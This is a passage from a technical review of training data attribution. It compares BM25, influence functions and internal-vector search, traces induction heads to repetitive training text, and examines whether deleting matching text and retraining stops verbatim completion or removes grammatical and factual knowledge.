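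BM25 did well throughout because each fact had distinctive words. Gradient methods got worse as the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50. TRAK's share of correct documents fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1, while the share for EK-FAC, which approximates the Hessian more closely, fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Adding irrelevant documents in the same format as the questions made both worse. The failure of gradient methods to find statements of a fact is therefore at least partly an error in the methods.

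Yu and colleagues traced the error to the way these methods score a document. Only a few of its tokens express the fact, but the standard score averages over all of them. The usual loss also gives little weight to tokens that the model already predicts well. If $p$ is the probability of the correct token, then

$$\nabla(-\log p) = (1 - p)\,\nabla\left(-\log \frac{p}{1 - p}\right)$$

The factor $1 - p$ is 0.5 for a token with a probability of 0.5 and 0.01 for one with a probability of 0.99. Once the model has learned a fact, the tokens that state it therefore contribute almost nothing. Using the log-odds gradient, which is the gradient on the right without this factor, restores their contribution.

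In one test with a simple gradient product, the share of correct documents was 0.01. Counting only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens raised it to 0.30. Using log-odds gradients instead raised it to 0.35, and doing both raised it to 1.00. Across all the tests, the two changes improved TrackStar by an average of 35 percentage points.

A method can find the right documents without measuring influence, so Yu and colleagues also removed each method's highest-ranked documents from an existing fact-tracing dataset and retrained the model. Removing TRAK's choices reduced accuracy by 8% with the original score and 40% with log-odds gradients. For EK-FAC, the two changes together increased the drop from 30% to 46%. TrackStar therefore probably missed some true sources in C4 as well. The passage about Gerlaw City could still be relevant, because a pretrained model can guess a fact from names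 and patterns, while a model can't guess the output of an invented function that way.

The better method also depends on what one is tracing. *Under the Influence* (2026) tested whether methods could find the training text responsible for several grammatical patterns and for facts. For reflexive pronouns such as "herself", BM25 found all of the relevant text, while influence functions found at most 30%. For sentences of the "there is" type, influence functions did better than BM25, finding up to 86%. Much of the difference is probably because a few distinctive words mark a reflexive, while "there" and "is" are common in all kinds of text.

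Influence functions also did better than BM25 on facts in that study, unlike in Yu's tests, but the comparison put BM25 at a disadvantage. The researchers subtracted the score for a false statement, such as "Paris is in Germany", from the score for the true one. The words shared by both statements canceled out, so BM25 in effect searched for "France" without "Paris".

### How far the methods agree

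When a fact's source is unknown, researchers can still check whether two methods choose the same documents. Anders and colleagues used Google's Gemini model to write 100 prompts and checked them by hand. They then had six small models complete the prompts, and ranked 100,000 documents for each completion, once with BM25 and once with EK-FAC. For OLMo 2 1B, the two top-100 lists had 11% of their documents in common, compared with the 0.1% expected from unrelated rankings.

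EK-FAC's top 1,000 documents included 34% of BM25's top 100, while BM25's top 1,000 included 28% of EK-FAC's top 100. Influence rankings computed without a Hessian shared only 1% of the top 100 with BM25. Two design choices could matter here. The researchers ranked documents by the absolute value of their influence, so the top documents include some that would make the completion less probable. And for models such as Llama 3.2, whose training data is secret, a high influence score doesn't show that the model ever saw the document, because any text can be scored.

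Scoring the 100,000 documents for one prompt took about an hour on 16 GPUs. At that rate, scoring the 3.16 billion documents in OLMo 2's training data would take more than three and a half years per prompt. Anders and colleagues therefore suggest collecting candidates with BM25 and reordering them by influence.

Their own results show that a first search with BM25 would miss many influential documents, which the later influence scores couldn't bring back. When they mixed EK-FAC's top documents with random ones, BM25 scored an influential document above a random one only about 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

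Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, made a broader comparison of 12 methods from four families, based on gradients, the model's internal states, vectors from separate embedding models, and word overlap. They fine-tuned seven base models on each of five datasets, covering general instructions, mathematics, code, reading comprehension and fact tracing, and compared the methods' scores for 1,000 documents in each case.

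Agreement between families of methods was low. One test measured how well one method's scores predict which of two documents another method ranks higher, where guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only within a family. Between families, it exceeded 65% only for word overlap paired with embedding vectors. Correlations between gradient methods and embedding vectors were close to zero.

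It is less clear how much agreement between families of methods depends on the task. The paper's abstract calls it task-dependent, but the results section describes it as largely unaffected by the task, and the statistical tests found only small effects of the dataset. The variation is easier to see in individual examples. In mathematics and code, methods from different families sometimes agreed on documents that broke problems down in the same way. BM25 often matched documents because they shared a standard instruction or persona unrelated to the problem.

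These results don't apply directly to a search of pretraining text. Schoenegger and Roth studied fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and their word-based methods compared whole documents, not exact spans such as those OLMoTrace finds. Their version of BM25 also differs from an ordinary search, because it treats two documents as similar if they have similar BM25 scores against the rest of the dataset. The study had no known sources, so low agreement shows that the families aren't interchangeable, but it doesn't show which of them is right.

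### Searching with a model's internal vectors

Some systems from 2026 search training data with the vectors a model produces as it writes, which avoids both word matching and gradients over the whole model. The largest example is Guide Labs' Steerling-8B. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system divides an answer into chunks and averages the model's internal vectors over each chunk. A small network converts each average into the format of an index that covers about 11 billion chunks of training text, and the system returns the nearest ones.

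The index compresses each vector from 4,096 bytes to 64 and takes up 808 gigabytes. When the researchers searched for 1,000 chunks taken from the index itself, the correct chunk was among the first ten results 96.8% of the time, which shows that the compression does little harm. This search didn't test whether the chunks returned for a new answer had any effect on that answer. Madsen and colleagues call the method "a scalable proxy for influence rather than a faithful or causal account".

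Ley and colleagues use a method closer to influence functions. Their model, PRISM, forms each prediction mainly from a few learned vectors called prototypes, which training keeps close to groups of similar training examples. The researchers calculate influence only through these prototypes, and they can store the necessary numbers in advance because each position in the training text uses only a few prototypes. In a test with a 124-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, this method was 470 times faster than EK-FAC.

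The two methods' rankings overlapped substantially, but Ley and colleagues treat EK-FAC as a reference rather than ground truth, so the overlap doesn't show that PRISM found the real causes. PRISM also requires a specially designed model. Adding prototypes to an ordinary model after training worked less well.

Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, tested internal vectors on documents with known contents. They continued training nine models on 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles and variants of them. The collection searched included decoys that kept an article's subject and style but changed or left out the facts needed to answer the questions. They then asked the models about the articles, sometimes in disguised or indirect ways, and checked whether each method placed a correct source among its first ten documents:

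| Method | Average success |
|---|---|
| Best text-based method for each model and type of question | 37.3% |
| SteerFuse (internal vectors plus text search) | 42.3% |
| ScoringModel (a ranker trained on known sources) | 52.2% |

SteerFuse compares the average internal vector a document produces with a vector for the answer's tokens, and combines the result with a text search. Li and colleagues found that about 96% of the gain from combining the two came from the text search. Internal vectors helped most when many of the question's words were replaced with unrelated ones in the prompt. The 11 text-based methods didn't include BM25, the strongest word-based method in the C4 experiment, so the results don't show that internal vectors would beat it.

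ScoringModel did better, but it had to be trained on answers whose source documents were already known. Ordinary pretraining data has no such examples, so a developer would have to create them, and a ranker trained on invented articles might work less well on real ones. Li and colleagues also warn that a high rank is "not a definitive causal claim about model training or generation".

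## Induction heads and repetitive training text

Influence functions can trace parts of a model, as well as its answers, to training text. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, used them to look for the text that most influenced induction heads, the attention heads that continue a passage by copying from earlier in it. This text was highly repetitive, such as XML files and documents in LaTeX, a markup language for mathematics. When the researchers retrained small models, this text made the heads form sooner, but they also formed without it.

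### How an induction head copies

When a passage contains token A followed by token B, and A appears again later, an induction head raises the probability that B comes next. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how two heads in different layers do this together. The first, a previous-token head, adds information about the preceding token to each position, so the position of B also records that A came before it. When A appears again, the induction head attends to the earlier position with that record, which holds B, and increases B's score.

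The rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occur in the training data. Olsson and colleagues stress that these heads are not "memorizing a fixed table of n-gram statistics". After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head and a table of counts might both favour "sat", so ordinary sentences are a poor test. Researchers instead use a sequence of random tokens followed by a copy of itself. The prefix-matching score is the average share of a head's attention that goes to the token it should copy:

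$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{i=1}^{L-1} A^{(h)}_{L+i,\;i+1}$$

Here $L$ is the number of random tokens before the copy starts, and $A^{(h)}_{t,u}$ is the share of attention that head $h$ gives to position $u$ when the model is at position $t$. In the sequence K P Z D K P Z D, $L$ is 4. At the second K, in position 5, the head should attend to the first P, in position 2. At the second P it should attend to the first Z, and at the second Z to the first D. If the attention shares for these three pairs are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the score is 0.8.

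Chen and colleagues averaged the score over 100 such sequences. In their models, it starts at about 0.1 and climbs steeply to between 0.4 and 0.5 early in training. This score measures only where a head attends, so for the smallest model they also switched off the main induction head and measured how far the correct token's score fell. The two measures followed the same course during training.

### Influence on a single head

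Chen and colleagues replace the query's loss in the general influence formula with a probe $f$, which measures how well the head copies, and they use only the head's own parameters, $\theta_h$:

$$\mathcal{I}(z) = -\nabla_{\theta_h} f^{\top}\, \hat{H}_{\theta_h}^{-1}\, \nabla_{\theta_h} L(z)$$

$L(z)$ is the ordinary loss on training sample $z$, and $\hat{H}_{\theta_h}$ is an EK-FAC approximation of the Hessian for the head's parameters $\theta_h$. Giving the sample slightly more weight shifts these parameters in proportion to $-\hat{H}_{\theta_h}^{-1}\, \nabla_{\theta_h} L(z)$, which is why the formula has a minus sign. The formula estimates the resulting change in $f$, so a positive result means that giving the sample more weight should strengthen the head.

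The probe also uses random sequences that repeat:

$$f = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{t} r_t \cdot u_{y_t}$$

$M$ is the number of sequences, $r_t$ is the head's output at position $t$, $y_t$ is the token it should copy, and $u_{y_t}$ is the vector the model uses to score that token. The product is the amount the head itself adds to the correct token's score. Because the tokens are random, a training sample can't rank highly just by containing the same words as the probe.

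Two of a head's four parameter matrices determine where it attends, and the other two determine what it copies from there. In the smallest model, the four matrices contain about 16,000 of the 14 million parameters, so the calculation takes much less compute than one over the whole model. A probe that measured only where the head attended selected samples that had a weaker effect on the heads.

Because the formula is restricted to one head, it also omits an indirect effect. An induction head depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, so a sample could help the induction head form by strengthening the previous-token head.

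### Removing and duplicating samples

Chen and colleagues tested the estimates on the four smallest Pythia models, which have between 14 and 160 million parameters. Pythia's training data and its order are public, so they could score the actual training sequences. Scoring all of them would have been too expensive, so they scored every sequence from the stretch of training in which the heads emerge:

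| Model | Training steps | Samples scored | Samples duplicated | Samples removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 14M | 1,000–1,999 | 1,024,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Pythia 31M | 0–1,199 | 1,228,800 | 120,000 | 120,000 |
| Pythia 70M | 0–999 | 1,024,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Pythia 160M | 0–799 | 819,200 | 100,000 | 80,000 |

They then retrained the models with the highest-scoring samples either removed or duplicated. To remove a sample, they left it in place but kept it from changing the weights, which preserved the order of the other samples. To duplicate samples, they inserted extra copies at a chosen step, such as step 900 for the 14M model. The paper gives 10% as the upper limit for both changes, although the duplicates for the 160M model came to 12% of the scored samples. As controls, they removed or duplicated the same number of randomly chosen samples.

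Removing the influential samples delayed or weakened the rise in the head's score, and duplicating them brought it forward. The random changes had little effect. Previous-token heads, for which samples were ranked separately, showed the same pattern. These results are much stronger evidence than the influence scores alone.

Samples chosen for one induction head also affected the others. In the 14M model, the top samples for the main induction head scored about ten times as high for other induction heads as for most other types of heads. The method therefore seems to find text that encourages copying in general rather than text that suits only one head.

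### What the influential samples have in common

The published examples vary widely, but all contain strings that appear again later in the same sample, so a model that copies can predict the later occurrences. They include an XML file of colour settings with consecutive, nearly identical blocks of encoded data, and a database of Romanian university courses that repeats the same long web address. The others are a short PHP program, a question about topology written in LaTeX, and a sample that repeats "Aczg" over and over.

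The researchers generated new text to test whether structure matters more than subject. They gave the 14M model's 2,000 top samples to another language model, DeepSeek-V3, which extracted about 900 patterns and wrote programs to produce more text with them. Adding this text raised the induction scores of all four models by 10% to 16% at the end of the measured interval. For the 160M model, patterns from the 14M model's top samples worked better than patterns from its own. The added text may have only sped up learning rather than made a lasting difference, because the scores were still changing when the interval ended.

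The number of repeated strings doesn't fully explain the rankings. In one control, Chen and colleagues added text that matched the influential samples in repeated two- and three-token strings, subject area and entropy (a measure of unpredictability). This text had a weaker effect than the influential samples.

One reason may be that some kinds of repetition are more useful than others. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) trained 60 small models on artificial text. They separately varied frequency, which is how often a token A appears again after an earlier A B, and reliability, which is how often B then follows. Induction heads formed with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9, but not with a frequency of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.1, although repeated pairs made up 9% of the text in both cases. In the second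 case, copying the earlier B would usually have given the wrong answer.

### Setting the pace and being needed

The influential samples affected when the heads formed much more than whether they formed. Models trained without these samples eventually reached scores similar to those of models trained with extra copies. Chen and colleagues describe the samples as necessary for the heads to develop, which is a stronger claim than their results support.

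The distribution of influence is consistent with this. Among samples with positive scores, the top 10% account for up to half of the total influence, leaving at least half spread over the other 90%. Even with a random 95% of samples in the window masked, the induction score still rose noticeably. Most training text apparently contains enough repetition to push the heads in the same direction.

Testing whether repetition is needed requires removing it from all samples, not just the most repetitive ones. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, came close to this with a two-layer model of 3 million parameters. They identified tokens that complete a repeated pair, such as the second "cat" in "the cat ... the cat", and changed how much these tokens counted in the training loss. They trained four models at each weight. With a weight of zero, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With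 a weight of two or four, they formed earlier and became stronger. Normal training usually produced one such head and sometimes two, while a weight of four often produced three.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, did something similar with a model of 1 billion parameters trained on the Pile. They excluded from the loss every token that completed a pair already seen in the same sequence, which was 31.7% of all tokens. In the normally trained model, 12 of the 128 attention heads had a prefix-matching score above 0.8, but only one did in the altered model. After 5,000 steps, the altered model correctly continued 13.3% of repeated random sequences, compared with 93.7% for the normal model. A third model, trained with the same number of tokens excluded at random, scored 93.5%, so the drop came from the choice of tokens and not from the smaller amount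 of training.

These two experiments may slightly overstate how much induction heads depend on repetition. The loss still included many places where A appears again but B doesn't follow, so training penalised copying B there and hardly ever rewarded copying. This penalty, as well as the missing reward, could partly explain the lack of strong heads.

Aoyama and colleagues avoided this problem by selecting natural text with different amounts of repetition. When only 30% of the training sequences contained a repeated pair, induction heads didn't form. Above that level, more repetition made the heads develop faster and end up stronger, but didn't significantly change when they started to form.

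The effect on final strength seems to conflict with the similar final scores in the Pythia experiments. The results most likely differ because Aoyama and colleagues changed the text throughout training, while Chen and colleagues changed it only during the window and left most of the repetition in place. Removing the top samples throughout training could have a more lasting effect.

Chen and colleagues found influential samples evenly spread over the window, so a sudden supply of repetitive text can't explain the sudden rise in the scores. Samples from earlier or later in training also worked when the researchers moved them to the middle of the window. But in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) found that giving repeated pairs more weight just as the heads began to form sped up their development much more than doing so earlier. The two findings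 are compatible because the supply of repetitive text can stay constant while its effect on the model changes.

### In-context learning

In-context learning is a model's ability to make better predictions by using earlier text in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues measured it by subtracting the loss on the 50th token of a text from the loss on the 500th. The more the earlier text helps, the more negative the result. They found that this number drops sharply when induction heads form, and proposed that these heads are responsible for most in-context learning.

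Chen and colleagues used a similar measure, comparing the 500th token with the average of the first 50. Removing influential samples slowed the development of both the heads and in-context learning, and duplicating the samples sped it up. They call this direct causal evidence for the link, while acknowledging that other factors could be involved. Retraining shows that the samples affect both, but not that they affect in-context learning only through the heads, because the model could also learn other ways of using the context from the same repetitive text.

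Another problem is that copying alone can produce a large improvement on the measure, because a text offers many more earlier strings to copy by the 500th token than by the 50th. Şahin and colleagues recalculated the measure using only tokens that copying can't predict. The sudden improvement in the normal model disappeared, and the model with few induction heads did about as well.

They also tested the two models on 34 tasks in which the model has to infer a rule from five examples. Given some countries with their capitals and then "Egypt", for instance, it should answer "Cairo". Some tasks have few possible answers, so the correct one often appears among the examples and a model can succeed partly by copying. The researchers therefore ran the tasks a second time with the correct answer left out of the examples:

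| Average accuracy on 34 tasks | Normal training | Repeated pairs excluded from the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Usual examples | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| Correct answer absent from the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |

The model with few induction heads did nearly as well in the first test and better in the second, so a model can learn to infer rules from examples without strong induction heads. Ordinary models may still use them, since Chen and colleagues cite experiments by Crosbie and Shutova in which switching off induction heads in trained models made the models worse at learning from examples. The safest reading of the Pythia results is that repetitive text speeds up copying, and that copying accounts for much of the usual in-context learning score.

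### Larger models and other behaviours

Chen and colleagues also applied the method to OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model took 384 GPU-hours, compared with 11.6 for Pythia 14M. They didn't retrain either OLMo 2 model, so they didn't test whether removing the samples that the formula ranks highly would change the heads.

The top samples are more loosely repetitive. They include an alphabetical run of words from "embassy" to "embolism", a list of television episodes numbered in order, and a list of search terms in which "magnesium hydroxide" has a different misspelling each time. The researchers suggest that induction heads in larger models may respond to more abstract patterns.

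However, the two model families also differ in training data. The Pile is a mixture of sources, while OLMo 2's pretraining data is nearly all filtered web pages. Lists of misspelled search terms are typical of web spam, so the change in the samples could reflect the corpus as much as model size. Applying the method to a larger Pythia model, which would have the same training data as the small ones, could separate the two effects.

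A score for one head also becomes less reliable as models grow. In Pythia 160M, the changes to the data reduced one induction head's score by 0.26 while other heads became stronger, seemingly compensating for it. Measuring only the first head would suggest that the model had become much worse at copying. It is safer to also measure the model's accuracy on repeated random sequences, as Şahin and colleagues did.

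Many behaviours that developers care about don't depend on any single head. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) extends the approach to how Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct refuses requests. It approximates the model's tendency to refuse as a weighted sum of features, which are patterns that a separate network extracts from the model's internal states. It then estimates how each of 200 fine-tuning examples changes that sum. The results depend on how well the sum describes refusal, and they carry the usual uncertainties of influence estimates.

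### Why searching for one string would miss the source

A survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), notes that gradient methods can find influential samples even when the model doesn't reproduce their text. Induction heads are an extreme case, because the influential samples don't share any particular text with each other either. A search for "Aczg" would find one kind of influential sample and miss the XML, the database and the LaTeX. Removing every document that contained "Aczg" would probably not visibly change the heads.

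A corpus-wide count also does not show where the repetitions occur. Suppose a product code several tokens long appears once in each of 1,000 documents. An index gives a count of 1,000, but a model can never copy the code from earlier in the same document. If the code instead appears ten times in each of 100 documents, the count is still 1,000, but 900 of the occurrences follow an earlier one in the same document. *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) also distinguishes repetition within a context from repetition across training samples. Repetition across samples can help a model memorise the code, but only repetition within a context rewards copying it from earlier in the text.

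An index such as infini-gram's could still help with a single string, because a researcher could count its matches in each document. But the repetition involves an enormous number of different strings, many of them confined to one document. Measuring it requires scanning the training sequences and checking, for each token, whether it completes a pair seen earlier in the same sequence. Şahin and colleagues got their figure of 31.7% from such a scan rather than by searching for a known phrase. Merullo and colleagues similarly wrote a program to count pairs of names in training batches.

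The same scan could compare slices of the corpus. If code or LaTeX papers had a much higher share of repeated pairs than other text, they would be the first slices to remove in a retraining test. Chen and colleagues chose individual samples by influence and never removed a whole slice, so their experiments don't show how much any one slice contributes. Nearly a third of the Pile's tokens complete a repeated pair, so a model trained without code or LaTeX would probably still form induction heads, but later.

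## Deleting matching text and retraining the model

The samples that help an attention head to form need not share a string, so searching for one string can't find them all. Even when a model reproduces a passage word for word, deleting every exact copy from the training data and retraining may not stop the model from producing it. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), a different group from the developers of infini-gram, tested this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. Their retrained models still produced about 40% of the deleted passages.

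### n-gram membership

Deleting a passage requires a rule for what counts as a copy. Under n-gram membership, a sequence $x$ is a member of a dataset $D$ if at least one run of $n$ consecutive tokens in $x$ also occurs somewhere in $D$:

$$x \text{ is a member} \iff \text{n-grams}(x) \,\cap \bigcup_{y \in D} \text{n-grams}(y) \neq \varnothing$$

If $n$ is the full length of $x$, then $x$ is a member only if the corpus contains an exact copy of it. If $n$ is 5, one shared 5-gram is enough, so a passage containing "at the end of the" is a member of almost any English corpus. The length of the longest match between a passage and a corpus is the largest $n$ for which the passage is a member.

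Developers use similar rules to check whether test questions have leaked into training data. Liu and colleagues note that OpenAI looked for shared strings of 50 characters for GPT-4, and Meta looked for shared runs of eight tokens for Llama 3.

### What the retrained models could still complete

The researchers trained four models with GPT-2's architecture, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters, on 33.6 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They then gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and let it continue with greedy decoding. They counted a sequence as completed if the model's next 25 tokens all matched the document's. The smallest model completed 76,648 sequences and the largest 175,813.

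To delete these sequences, the researchers moved a 50-token window through the training data and removed every window that shared an n-gram with any of them. They trained a new model from scratch on the remaining text and gave it the same prompts:

| Filter | Training text kept | Still completed (1.6B model) | Still completed (2.8B model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies (n = 50) | 99.95% | 40.1% | 40.7% |
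| n = 20 | 99.4% | 8.0% | 8.7% |
| n = 10 | 98.4% | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| n = 5 | 69% | 1.1% | 1.0% |

Longer sequences gave much the same result. With 100 tokens instead of 50, the 1.6-billion-parameter model still completed 43% after exact deletion.

A small part of the drop from 100% to 40% may be due to chance rather than deletion. The researchers had selected sequences that the first model completed, and a second model trained on the same data would probably miss some of them by chance. They did the exact-deletion run five times with the 1.6-billion-parameter model. Each run completed about 41% of the sequences, but only 23% were completed in all five, and the second run missed 18% of those the first had completed. All five runs used the filtered data. Retraining on the unfiltered data would show how much of the original drop was due to chance.

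One reason the sequences survived is that many had near-duplicates in the training data. One sequence quoted the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution, and another page had the same passage with "where in" instead of "wherein". Another sequence came from a website selling essays, which used the same sales pitch for every essay and changed only the title. An exact filter removes a copy only if all 50 tokens match, so a copy with one extra space can stay in the data.

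Stronger filters remove these copies but leave shorter overlaps. With n = 20, the remaining text can still share runs of up to 19 tokens with a deleted sequence. A page about playing "amp" in a word game survived this way because the same site had nearly identical pages about "locum" and "dona".

With n = 5, most of the surviving sequences were patterns that a model can continue without having seen that particular text, such as the alphabet, the ten times table or a numbered list. To check this, the researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-2 XL and to a model trained on a separate part of FineWeb-Edu. They also asked Gemini 1.5 Pro which survivors were simple patterns. By all three measures, predictable sequences made up a larger share of the survivors when the filter was stronger.

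Liu and colleagues found no survivor that looked like original writing the model had happened to reproduce. However, they searched for near-duplicates of only a few randomly chosen survivors because the search was resource-intensive. They found near-duplicates for all of these, but the sample is too small to estimate what share of the 40% each explanation covers.

### Learning a text from altered copies

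The researchers also ran the experiment by adding text instead of deleting it. They chose recent texts of about 250 tokens, including a news article about the sprinter Noah Lyles and a Google post about a quantum computing chip. They made 2,000 altered copies of each text and used them to fine-tune Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters.

| Change to each copy | Result |
|---|---|
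| Keep one stretch of the text and fill the rest with random tokens | Mostly failed with stretches of 25 tokens; some models succeeded with 100 |
| Replace scattered tokens with random ones | Even the smallest model succeeded with about half the tokens replaced |
| Switch letters between capitals and lower case | Generally succeeded |

A completion counted as successful if it was more than 90% similar to the original, so not every successful completion was perfect. Larger models did better, and a few dozen training steps could be enough for success.

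Switching letters between upper and lower case changes the tokens, so an index of tokens would find no match for the text, even though a person would recognise it at once.

The claim that the copies share no n-grams with the original holds only for a large enough $n$. A copy that keeps a 100-token stretch shares a run of 100 tokens. If each token has an independent 50% chance of being replaced, a given run of 10 original tokens survives in about one copy in 1,000, or about two of the 2,000 copies, and a given run of 25 survives in only one copy in 34 million. Searching for 10-token strings would therefore probably expose these copies, but searching for 25-token strings would not. The researchers also describe a stricter version that replaces tokens at regular intervals, so that no run above a chosen length survives.

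### Grammar without direct examples

A model's knowledge of grammar is even harder to trace by matching, because a model can judge sentences that nobody has written before. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (October 2026), Dai, Zhou and colleagues studied what happens when a model is trained without certain sentences that don't contain the construction being tested.

They tested 15 constructions with pairs of similar sentences, only one of which is grammatical. A model is right if it gives the grammatical one the higher probability. For each construction, they used hand-written rules to find direct evidence, meaning training sentences that contain the construction itself. For example, one pair tests whether the model prefers "themselves" to "herself" after "a lot of actresses that thought about Alice healed". The rule for this construction matches sentences that contain a word such as "themselves"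 and have a relative clause in the subject, like "that thought about Alice". Another rule matches any sentence in which "only" comes before a word like "any" or "ever".

Next, they used influence functions to rank 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences by how much each one supported the model's preference for the grammatical versions. They set aside the direct evidence and took the 60,000 highest-ranked sentences that remained, about 2.5% of the corpus. They then trained new models without these sentences and tested them on pairs not used in the ranking. As a control, they removed 60,000 random sentences of the same length and with similarly common words.

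The models had 67 million parameters, and the researchers ran every comparison with five sets of starting weights. The table gives the average accuracy for each construction, with the correct option first in each example:

| Construction | Example | Random sentences removed | Influential sentences removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive at the front | It's herself who Karen criticized / criticized Karen | 50.7% | 6.3% |
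| "Only" with "ever" | Only / Even Bill would ever complain | 83.9% | 42.0% |
| Superlative quantifier | No man has revealed more than / at least 5 forks | 72.5% | 40.1% |
| Question with "ever" | Should I ever join? / I should ever join. | 33.0% | 3.7% |
| Reflexive after a relative clause | Actresses that thought about Alice healed themselves / herself | 62.1% | 33.6% |
| Negation with "ever" | Those banks had not / really ever lied | 74.8% | 57.4% |
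| Pronoun in an inner clause | Carlos said that Lori helped him / himself | 77.9% | 61.7% |
| Verb after a relative clause | Boys that aren't disturbing Natalie suffer / suffers | 76.5% | 64.2% |
| Pronoun as subject | Tara thinks that she / herself sounded like Wayne | 94.4% | 82.7% |
| Verb after a prepositional phrase | A sketch of lights doesn't / don't appear | 90.1% | 80.4% |
| Determiner and noun | That grocery store / stores | 94.2% | 85.6% |
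| Determiner, adjective and noun | Those lucky guys / guy | 86.0% | 78.3% |
| Passive | Jeffrey's sons are insulted / smiled by Tina | 86.6% | 80.8% |
| "There" with a quantifier | There aren't many / all lights darkening | 96.8% | 92.4% |
| Subject and verb | The dress / dresses crumples | 93.1% | 89.9% |

Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing random ones did, for every construction and all five sets of starting weights. Removing a construction's own influential sentences lowered its accuracy by a median of 11.4 points, while removing those chosen for another construction lowered it by 0.3 points.

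One of the removed sentences was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves". It has no relative clause, so the rule for "themselves" after a relative clause doesn't match it, but its reflexive correctly agrees with "personalities". Shared words alone don't explain the effect. When Dai and colleagues instead removed the 60,000 sentences that BM25 ranked as most similar to the test pairs, accuracy barely changed for most constructions.

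The largest drops are the hardest to interpret. A model that knew nothing about a construction would be right about half the time, but two of the retrained models averaged below 10%, which means they consistently preferred the ungrammatical version. Influence functions pick out the sentences that favour the correct answer, so removing those sentences gives more weight to the ones that favour the wrong answer. For constructions that the original model had hardly learned, the removal may mostly have changed its preference for a particular sentence template. The smaller drops for well-learned constructions, such as the drop from 94% to 83% for "she" as a subject, are better evidence about grammar.

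The filter also missed some sentences that were effectively direct evidence. Its rule for determiners and nouns covers only 450 nouns, and "products" isn't one of them, so it missed "those products". The researchers didn't check a sample by hand, so they don't know how common such misses were.

They could compare direct and indirect evidence for only five constructions, because the others had fewer than 60,000 direct examples. In all five, removing 60,000 direct examples lowered accuracy less than removing the influential sentences. This doesn't show that direct evidence matters less, because they chose the direct examples at random and many others often remained in the corpus.

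### How much text to delete

When researchers remove all the direct evidence they can find, the effect can be much larger. *Under the Influence* tests this on four grammatical patterns, using training sets of up to 5.6 billion tokens. With the larger training sets, accuracy on three of the four patterns fell to about chance or below. For words such as "anymore", which normally need a negation, accuracy fell from 86% to 54%. In contrast, *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) reports that removing direct evidence had limited effects, which varied with the construction and the type of model.

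Some of this disagreement probably comes from how broadly each study defines direct evidence. The rule for reflexives after a relative clause removes only about one sentence in 10,000, so nearly all ordinary uses of "themselves" stay in the corpus. A broader rule would remove many of those too, leaving the model much less to learn from.

Facts are harder to remove than most of these patterns. In *Under the Influence*, the researchers removed every sentence that mentioned both terms of a fact, and for rarer terms, sentences that mentioned either one. Accuracy for the model trained on Wikipedia fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The original model got about 660 of the 3,221 tested facts right. The retrained model missed 261 of those but got about 160 others right. Some of the gains may have come from fewer competing answers. With mentions of Warsaw removed, for instance, the model could correctly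 choose Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic. The researchers trained only one model per condition, so chance may also account for some of the changes.

Sentences that mention only a fact's subject can also help a model recall the fact. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) describes models trained on English and then on Persian text. When the researchers removed Persian sentences that mentioned both subject and object, the model scored 30.1% on one measure of recall. When they removed every sentence that mentioned the subject, it scored 24.4%, almost the same as the English model's 24.1%.

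A drawback of broader deletion is that it changes more of the training data. In experiments with OLMo 2, Nadkarni and colleagues replaced 0.5% to 4.7% of documents to remove pairs of terms, but 17.3% to 43.7% to remove the individual terms. The strongest filter for verbatim passages removed 31% of all tokens. The *Unified Assessment* also points out that removing complicated questions leaves simpler text, which may help a model learn the remaining patterns.

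### When a search finds nothing

A model can learn a passage from its training data even when a search of that data for the passage returns a count of zero. The fine-tuned models learned the article about Noah Lyles entirely from altered copies of it, and a search for a long enough string from the article would have found nothing.

Formatting differences can also produce a count of zero. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, used infini-gram to count 12 passages from well-known novels, extending each a word at a time. Most kept the same count up to 40 words, but a few fell to less than a tenth of it after about 25 words, and one reached zero within 10. The copies differed in punctuation or line breaks, and each difference ended the match. A whole paragraph of 140 words usually had a count of zero, even though the corpus contained many copies of the book.

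An exact count is therefore a minimum for the number of copies in the indexed text. A better search would try variants of the passage and shorter pieces of it. Nik Khah also started every batch of queries with a sentence known to be in the corpus, because a failed query can look like a count of zero.

Even a thorough search for variants wouldn't find the source of a grammatical preference. The sentence about ESPN's personalities shares almost no words with the one about actresses and Alice. A zero count for a sentence is good evidence that the model didn't copy it from an exact duplicate in that corpus, but very little evidence of where the model learned to write such sentences.

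### When a search finds a match

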